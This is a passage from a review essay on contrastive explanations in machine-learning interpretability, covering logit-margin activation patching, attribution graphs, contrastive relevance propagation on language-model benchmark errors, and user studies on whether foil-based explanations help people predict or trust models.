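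In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences that name two people. In one of them, Mary and John have gone to a shop, and the text ends after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the foil is "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56. Yet the average probability of the right name was only 49%. The other name rarely had a comparable probability, so most of the remaining probability must have gone to other tokens, perhaps words such as "the" or "her". A fall in the probability of "Mary" could therefore reflect a shift toward "John" or a shift toward tokens that aren't names.

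The researchers looked at *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. To test a head, they first ran the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names and recorded what the head sent directly to the output. They then ran the model on the original sentence, substituted the recorded values, and measured how much the margin fell.

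Replacing any of three heads in the last few layers sharply lowered the margin. These heads copied whichever name they attended to, which was usually Mary. Replacing two other heads raised the margin. Working backwards from these heads, Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that John's name appears twice, and others then direct the copying heads' attention away from it.

This test refines a simpler method called *activation patching*, which needs three runs of the model:

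1. Run the model on the original prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on a changed prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the changed prompt again, but copy one saved activation from the first run into the same place.

If the copied activation moves the output back towards "Paris", it carries information that matters for the answer. The foil here is "Rome", the right answer to the changed prompt. Researchers usually report the share of the lost margin that the activation recovers. If the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" is 3.5 on the original prompt, −3.5 on the changed prompt and −1.75 on the changed prompt with the copied activation, the activation has recovered 1.75 of the 7 points lost, or 25%.

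Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this margin with the probability of the right answer. They recommend the margin, partly because it cancels out effects that both answers share. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model might not write a name without this head, but the head doesn't help it choose between the two. The head therefore has no effect on the margin, though it could affect the probability or the logit of "Mary".

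Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a negative effect meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had found working against the right name scored −0.022, so it was not counted. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither head using probability, but still detected both using the margin.

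The choice of measure also affected where a larger model, GPT-2 XL, seemed to process facts. Zhang and Nanda restored activations at each token of a subject's name and summed the effects across layers. The last token's effect was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by the margin.

Later guides mostly favor measuring the margin, which is the difference between the two tokens' logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers the margin to counting how many predictions change. With an average margin of 3.5, the right name is about 33 times as probable as the other, so replacing an activation could remove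 half the margin without changing any predictions.

All this depends on the foil matching the question. A circuit for "Mary rather than John" leaves out whatever makes the model write a name at all. To find that, a researcher would need a foil such as "the". Activation patching makes the foil easy to choose because the changed prompt has its own right answer. A prompt corrupted with random noise has no second answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to use the foil from the swapped prompt to compare the two methods.

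### What attribution graphs explain

Activation patching tests components chosen in advance. *Attribution graphs* give a more detailed picture of how a model processes one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs with *transcoders*, which are networks trained to imitate parts of the original model using a few active features, many of which people can interpret. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on every other. For that prompt, the direct effects of features on one another and on the logits are then linear, so they can be added up.

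Such a graph normally explains the logit of one or more output tokens. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces the token's logit back through features for saying the right letters and a feature that is active inside any acronym. If the foil were another acronym, such as "DAC", the general acronym feature would probably support both and cancel out, leaving the features that select the last letter. If the foil were an ordinary word, the acronym feature might be the main part of the explanation.

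The average logit of the whole vocabulary wouldn't work as a foil. Most of the tokens it averages over would be implausible rivals, as with mean contrast, so subtracting it would leave the evidence for an acronym in the explanation.

The software that most people can use for this, the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), works similarly. By default, it explains the ten most probable tokens, or fewer if those already make up 95% of the probability, and gives each token its own node in the graph. Because direct effects are linear, a user can subtract a feature's direct effect on one token's logit from its direct effect on another's to get its direct effect on the margin between them.

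But the full graph is too large to read, and Ameisen and colleagues' method of pruning it can remove features that separate the chosen token from the foil. The method ranks features by the absolute size of their influence, weighting each output token by its probability. A feature that strongly raises two probable tokens equally therefore ranks high, although it doesn't separate them. The method may also remove a feature that mainly lowers an improbable foil, because that feature ranks low. A foil outside the top ten tokens isn't in the graph.

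Making the margin the target before shortening the graph avoids this problem. Hanna and colleagues, citing Wang and colleagues' comparison of two names, allow this in their library, and the *circuit-tracer* package includes a demonstration of user-chosen targets. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* shows how to do the same for ordinary input attributions in text generation. Since these tools exist, the main obstacle is habit. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that also process images, but still ends them at output logits. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replaces the token's logit with a probe's score for a concept, which explains why the network represents that concept rather than why it chose one token over another.

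A graph of the margin could still miss the main reason for a choice, because freezing the attention patterns leaves out how the model computed them. In the sentence about Mary and John, the copying heads output whichever name they attend to, and other heads influence which name that is. A graph with frozen attention could show that the model copied "Mary" without showing why it didn't copy "John". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this general limitation.

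### Explaining real mistakes

Names and landmarks make neat examples because the experimenter writes the prompts and knows the foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrastive approach to mistakes that models made on ordinary benchmarks. In this study, the fact is the first wrong token, and the foil is a token that would have led to a correct answer.

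The mistakes came from two relatively small open models in the Qwen3 series. The 0.6-billion-parameter model made the mistakes on benchmarks for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus). The 4-billion-parameter model made the mistakes on GAIA2, where the model uses simulated apps to carry out long tasks and the input averages more than 12,000 tokens.

To explain a mistake, Tan and colleagues start with the margin of the wrong token over the foil and pass it backwards through the network with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation called AttnLRP:

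1. In the final layer, the margin splits exactly into a contribution from each number in the last internal vector.
2. Special rules replace the curved parts of each layer with linear approximations, so that the method can divide these contributions among the vectors in the layer below. In practice, a modified gradient calculation does this in one backward pass.
3. At the input, adding up the contributions of all the numbers in a token's vector gives that token a single score. A positive score means that the token favoured the mistake, and a negative score means that it favoured the foil.

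If the resulting heat map of the input doesn't explain the mistake, they build a graph showing how much relevance passes between the internal vectors at different layers. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, this graph doesn't need transcoders, which makes it practical for much longer inputs. But its nodes are whole internal vectors rather than features a person could name.

In the clearest example, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and told the model not to use commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, and the foil was " and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma. Its score was not negative in the smallest model, but it was clearly negative in the 4-billion-parameter model.

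Tan and colleagues also compared attribution methods on this case. The plain gradient gave its strongest signals to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". If "commas" had a large positive score, this would fit with the missing negative score and mean that the instruction's mention of commas made the model more likely to write one. The heat map would then suggest a more specific problem than a failure to notice the instruction. Rewording the instruction to avoid the word "commas" would be an easy way to test this.

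In another case, the prompt was a request for two product names in double angle brackets, with an instruction to repeat the request word for word before answering. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, instead of an opening bracket, probably because it was still copying. The heat map showed evidence for both tokens and didn't reveal why "First" won by a margin of 5.25. In the graph, the bracket overtook "First" at layer 16, but "First" then gained more in the later layers. The graph shows where the model went wrong, but not what happened there.

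### How many mistakes the method explains

Tan and colleagues sorted the cases into those the heat map explained, those only the graph explained, and those neither explained. The heat map alone explained most cases for IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but a substantial share of the MATH cases remained unexplained even with the graph.

Two annotators made these judgements. Only explained cases went on to a second step, in which the annotators named the type of failure. Tan and colleagues' counts of the cases labelled at each step give a rough idea of how the benchmarks differ. In the first round of annotation, 18 of 21 IFEval cases reached the second step, compared with 12 of 19 EvalPlus cases and 5 of 16 MATH cases.

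Arithmetic errors are understandably harder to explain. In one problem, the model correctly wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The parts of the context that call for a digit support both options equally, so the contrast removes them. This leaves only the calculation, and no word in the prompt contains its result. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons instead of whole vectors. In another mathematics error, most of the relevance came from the marker at the beginning of the text and hardly any from the reasoning steps.

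The annotators' judgements weren't very reliable at first. Choosing from three categories, they agreed on whether and how a case was explained in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed the definitions, agreement rose to 88% on a further set of 34 EvalPlus cases. Tan and colleagues don't report agreement after discussion for the other benchmarks.

The most common failure was giving too little weight to relevant tokens, such as "commas". Among 20 of the IFEval cases, 70% had only this problem, 5% had only too much weight on irrelevant tokens, and 25% had both.

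These labels explain less than they appear to. When a model chooses the wrong token, the evidence for that token must have outweighed the evidence for the foil, so almost any mistake can be described as too much weight on one side or too little on the other. The useful information is which tokens had unexpected scores, and that depends on what the annotator thinks the model should have used. In a programming task, for example, the small model began a loop with the parameter "a" when it should have first found the smaller of two numbers. Tan and colleagues classify an earlier "(a" in the prompt as irrelevant, but it is normal for a program to use its own parameters.

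A masking test gives more objective evidence. For 60 randomly chosen failures from all four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Cases where the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, a similar method | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

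The highest-scoring tokens affect the choice, and AttnLRP finds them more efficiently than the gradient does. But the test counted a switch to any other token, not only to the foil, and masking two important words might just make the prompt confusing. The test also didn't compare the results with masking random tokens or with an ordinary explanation of the wrong token's logit, so we can't tell how much the foil helped. It succeeded in all 60 cases, although some were probably mathematics errors that nobody could explain. Counting how often the foil became the first choice would have tested the contrastive explanation more directly.

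### What the selection of cases leaves out

Tan and colleagues excluded most mistakes from the analysis. They kept a case only if they could identify the first wrong token, find a foil that corrected the answer when it replaced that token, and confirm that the margin was above 1. At a margin of 1, the wrong token is about 2.7 times as probable as the foil. They chose this threshold to exclude differences small enough to come from rounding.

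| Benchmark | Failures collected | Usable pair | Excluded because no foil was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

That leaves about 196 of 926 failures, or 21%. Some of the counts are inconsistent. The exclusions listed for IFEval would leave 13.5% rather than 20.8%, and an appendix describes 57 cases as all the clean ones from three of the benchmarks, but the percentages imply about 145. Even if the heat maps had explained every usable IFEval case, that would have covered only about a fifth of the model's failures on that benchmark.

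The excluded failures probably also differ in kind from the selected ones. If changing one token corrects the answer, the model must have been able to do the rest of the task. This test excludes mistakes that come from missing knowledge or from many small errors that build up. The selection therefore favours slips at one identifiable point, where an explanation of one token should work best. MATH kept the largest share of its failures and still had the most unexplained ones, so the results for the other benchmarks might look worse if their harder cases had stayed in.

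Selection also affects comparisons between models. Tan and colleagues took IFEval mistakes made by the smallest model and gave them to models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the larger models, the margins of the wrong tokens mostly fell, and the instructions in the prompt clearly counted against the mistakes, which they had not done in the smallest model. They saw similar changes in Olmo-3-7B-Think during training, starting from mistakes it had made early on. They conclude that larger and better-trained models improve for the right reasons.

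Part of this change would appear in any case. If examples are chosen because one model got them badly wrong, another model will almost certainly do better on them, even if the two are equally good overall. The scores divide up the margin, so their total should also fall when the margin does. The shift in the instruction's share is better evidence, because the fall could have come from other parts of the text. Including tokens that the larger model got wrong and the smaller one got right would show how much of the improvement comes from selection.

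### Choosing a foil in open-ended text

The hardest step for IFEval and GAIA2 was finding the foil, which starts with finding the mistake. Four large language models each proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens at most three positions apart in 87% to 89%. Agreement within three positions is reasonable for locating a mistake in a text, but it is less reassuring for a contrastive explanation, because the model being explained chooses between different candidates at each position.

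For the foil, Tan and colleagues took the highest-ranked of the model's ten most probable tokens that would lead to a better answer. If there was none, they searched the top ten of a larger model from the same series, and if that failed too, they chose a token by hand. Taking the highest-ranked candidate gives a close alternative that fits the grammar, so most of the evidence the two tokens share should cancel. Requiring it to improve the answer also ensures that the comparison is with a token the user would have wanted, since the runner-up might be another mistake or a different way of making the same one.

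Several foils can still pass these checks. After "golden halls", the model could have followed the instruction by continuing with " and", a full stop or a new line. For 12 randomly chosen failures, Tan and colleagues tried three other foils per case. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same.

They take this as a sign that the conclusions don't depend much on the foil. It could also mean that the scores mostly reflect the evidence for the wrong token, whatever the alternative. Applying the same overlap measure to the contrastive explanations and an ordinary explanation of the wrong token's logit would help distinguish these interpretations. If that overlap were also about 7.5, naming a foil would have added little in these cases. Foils that test different distinctions, like "blanc" and "noire" in the French example, would be a harder test than several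 alternatives to the same comma.

A single token may also be too small a unit to explain. The difference between a right and a wrong answer often lies in a phrase or a chain of steps, and Tan and colleagues propose extending their method to these. Nguyen describes explaining the log-probability of a whole passage, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. One possible extension is to subtract the sum for one answer from the sum for another, which would give a margin between complete answers. But a longer answer usually has a lower total because it has more tokens, and even two answers with the same meaning may differ in many words that have nothing to do with the mistake. The foil would therefore have to be as close as possible to what the model wrote, changing only what made it wrong.

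## Whether contrastive explanations help people

Many researchers expect contrastive explanations to suit their readers. Jacovi and colleagues, for instance, write that people intuitively give and interpret explanations contrastively, which agrees with Miller's survey of human explanation. If this is right, an explanation with an explicit foil should help people more than one without.

"Help" can mean that people get better at predicting what the model will do, that they make better decisions with its advice, or that the explanation matches the reasons they would give themselves. An explanation can help in one of these senses but not another, because a model may rely on something that no person would give as a reason.

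### Predicting which word a model chose

Yin and Neubig tested whether explanations help people predict a model's choices, using ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student read the beginning of a sentence, saw two easily confused candidates for the next word, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Usually they also saw an explanation that coloured the earlier words by their scores, and said whether it had been useful. GPT-2 was right in half of the sentences, so a student who always picked the correct word would score 50%. The students made 4,000 judgments, 800 for each type of explanation and 800 with none.

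| Explanation | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 74.50% | 48.25% | – |
| Gradient times input, ordinary | 64.00% | 78.25% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.62% | 79.00% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.12% | 79.00% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62% | 77.00% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

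Naming the foil led to 13 more correct answers out of 800 with gradient times input and 12 more with erasure. The gain came mainly from sentences where GPT-2 was wrong, on which contrastive erasure led to 20 more correct answers than ordinary erasure. Where GPT-2 was right, it led to 8 fewer. Anticipating a model's mistakes is probably more valuable than anticipating its correct answers, but 52.25% accuracy on the mistakes is hardly better than chance.

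Yin and Neubig report that both overall gains are statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for differences between students and between word pairs. This is surprising, because two sets of 800 independent answers would often differ by two percentage points by chance. The answers also weren't fully independent, because each student saw the same type of explanation for all 40 sentences with a given word pair. Each type therefore has only about 20 blocks of 40 answers.

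The students also saw each explanation while they predicted the choice it explained. If a woman's name has a high positive score, for example, GPT-2 probably chose "herself" over "himself". Yin and Neubig argue that scores for input words don't easily reveal the answer. Even so, the experiment tested whether students could read an explanation, not whether they had learned how GPT-2 behaves. Testing that would require new sentences without explanations.

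Adding the foil changed the students' opinions of erasure much more than their accuracy. They rated the contrastive version useful 18 percentage points more often, but it raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. The ratings were related to accuracy, since students who saw contrastive erasure were right 71% of the time when they found it useful and 54% when they didn't. But this might be because an easy sentence makes both the answer and the explanation seem clear.

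### Agreement with the reasons people give

Eberle and colleagues tested whether contrastive attributions come closer to human reasons. They trained small, base and large versions of the language models RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 to sort biographies into five medical occupations. They compared the models' attributions with the words that annotators had marked with and without a foil. Three annotators marked each biography, and a word counted as a human reason if at least two of them chose it. The researchers measured how well these words agreed with the same number of the model's highest-scoring words.

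Attributions with a foil did not agree better with human reasons than attributions without one. For relevance propagation on the three base models, overall agreement was similar with and without a foil, with a maximum difference of 0.06 on Cohen's kappa. If contrastive explanations were closer to human ones, a foil should have improved agreement, especially with people who also had a foil.

One explanation is that the foil often changed the attributions very little. On the biographies, the rank correlation between ordinary and contrastive attributions was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa and 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2. For T5 it was only 0.38 to 0.62, so the foil changed the rankings considerably, but T5's top words still didn't come noticeably closer to people's. The two kinds of attribution were also more alike when the model's prediction was more certain.

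People marked half as many words when given a foil, but the comparison leaves out this effect, the clearest the foil had on them. The researchers always took as many words from the model as people had chosen, so the comparison couldn't show whether an attribution method narrowed the explanation by itself. When they measured how concentrated the models' scores were, the foil made little difference except in T5. Five occupations may also be too few. Eberle and colleagues point out that a dentist and a psychologist are easy to tell apart, and that hundreds of closely related classes might give a different result.

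Agreement with people measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. In this dataset, 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. Gendered words were often among the five highest-scoring words for these two occupations, but the annotators marked none of them. An explanation that exposed a model's reliance on "she" would therefore score lower on agreement, even though people would learn something important about the model from it.

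### Confidence without understanding

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, measured how convincing people found a contrastive heat map. Their method changes an image slightly to lower the fact's logit and raise the foil's, then maps how the network's internal features differ between the two versions. One hundred engineering students looked at ten images and guessed how the model might label each one. They then saw the model's result with three heat maps and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 4.34 for the new method, 4.02 for Grad-CAM and 2.93 for I-GOS, another heat-map method. At the end, 92% said the contrastive explanation had increased their confidence.

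The students in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* made their guesses before they saw the heat maps, so those guesses can't show whether the maps improved anyone's predictions. The researchers asked how well each map convinced the students of the model's result. A map that made every label look reasonable, including wrong ones, would do well on that question. But when a model makes a mistake, a good explanation should often make people less confident in it.

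People can also feel that they understand a system better without getting better at predicting it. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised people on insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules said they understood the app's decisions better than people who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting what it would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

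Explanations that have no foil show the same gap. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after they saw an AI system's answer and 48.8% after they saw an explanation of it. Their average confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

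The result was different in an experiment with logic questions from a law school admission test. People who read a language model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. Perhaps a written argument is easier to check than a heat map or a description of a visual pattern.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people learn to predict a simulated classifier's output from highlighted parts of a graph. They varied the accuracy of these explanations by changing how much the highlights overlapped with the part of the graph that decided the class. People's ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding were related to how well they predicted the classifier only when the highlights were fully correct. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what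 the classifier had used. People looking at a heat map from a real network usually can't tell how accurate it is, so they can't tell whether to trust their sense that they understand the network.

The evidence on trust has a similar problem. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that plan actions from goals and beliefs, not neural classifiers. Among 104 people, contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for a pancake-making robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for a rescue drone. But people who received no explanation gave medians of 3.33 and 3.5, and Winikoff found no significant difference between them and either of the other groups. The contrastive explanations may only have avoided a loss of trust caused by the longer, full ones.

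### Learning from a comparison with a likely answer

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a foil can help. In the study, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI system suggests pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable. The contrastive explanation compares pilates with the exercise many people would choose, resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

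The researchers predicted this foil with a model trained on the choices of non-experts. They then used an expert's weights to score how well each exercise suited the character's fitness, goals and preferences, and subtracted one exercise's scores from the other's. This is the same calculation as splitting a linear model's margin among its features. GPT-4 then turned the differences into sentences.

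Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then five more alone. The table gives their accuracy on the last five, adjusted for their accuracy on the first five, and how often they followed the AI system's advice when it was wrong.

| Help received | Later accuracy without AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
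| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, participant's own answer as foil | 43% | 59% |

People learned more from contrastive explanations with a predicted foil than from ordinary ones, a difference of 8 percentage points, or 0.4 questions out of five. The predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant, so some of the benefit could come from seeing any two options compared. Buçinca and colleagues note that even a randomly chosen exercise was usually a fairly sensible choice for the character.

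The comparison with people who had no help is less reliable. The researchers removed participants who scored below 20% during the 14 questions, but only from the groups that had AI help. This could have made those groups look better, although it shouldn't favour one kind of explanation over another.

Contrastive explanations didn't improve decisions while people had the AI system's help. Accuracy was 56% with a predicted foil, 57% with the participant's own answer as the foil and 58% with ordinary explanations. When the system was wrong, people got 14% right with its help and 29% without it. The experiment's design made a contrastive explanation unlikely to correct these mistakes, because the predicted foil was wrong whenever the system's suggestion was wrong. As in the other studies, people's feelings were a poor guide, since how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they learned.

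The experiment used a simulated AI system with a known scoring rule and measured what people learned about exercise. The results are therefore evidence that a well-chosen comparison can teach people about a task, but weaker evidence about whether a contrastive attribution helps anyone understand a neural network.

### The foil the user has in mind

When asked why he robbed banks, Willie Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, use this example to show how an answer can go wrong when the question doesn't state the foil. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them.

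Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people 15 short stories, each with three possible foils. One group chose the foil they thought a questioner had in mind. Other groups chose the event most likely to happen next, the one closest to what had happened, or the one that could have happened instead. The first group's choices had a correlation of 0.58 with the events people expected, 0.62 with the closest events and 0.82 with those that could have happened instead. The questions were about everyday actions, so the results may not carry over to classifiers, but they give some reason to doubt that a user's foil will be the model's second most probable class, which Ross and colleagues used for their text edits, or the most similar class, which Finer-CAM uses by default.

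An explanation can mislead users when it doesn't match the comparison they have in mind, whether or not the method uses a foil. Consider again the dentist's biography, which mentions medical school, patients and dental implants. Suppose a user wonders why the model didn't choose "accountant", but the method uses "surgeon" as the foil without saying so. The explanation highlights only the implants, and the user may conclude that medical school had nothing to do with the choice. Another user wonders why the model didn't choose "surgeon" but sees an ordinary explanation, which highlights all three details. This user may wrongly conclude that the model treats medical school as a reason to prefer "dentist" to "surgeon".

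Something like this may have happened in one of Winikoff's scenarios, where people preferred the full explanation. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with flipping it by throwing, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. That would have mattered to anyone wondering why the robot flipped it at all.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) suggests either asking users what outcome they expected or trying to predict it. Asking is more reliable but can be unwelcome. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who gave their own answer before reading why the AI system's choice was better felt less competent and less in control than people who saw a predicted foil from the start. Asking people only what they expected might not have that effect, since it needn't lead to criticism of their decision.

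Predicting the foil is less intrusive but can be wrong. Besch and Gerstenberg gave their stories to four language models, none of them from the latest generation. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched most people's choice in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's did in 10. Two smaller models matched in only 5 or 6, about what guessing would give.

When a question doesn't state a foil, Winikoff's method can also include every reason that matters for at least one possible foil. This avoids leaving out the reason the user wanted, and works when there are only a few alternatives. With a language model's tens of thousands of tokens, it would bring back most of the evidence that a contrastive explanation is supposed to filter out. It may be more practical to let users change the foil themselves, which takes little computation with a linear attribution method. Displaying the foil's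 name would also tell them which comparison the heat map shows.
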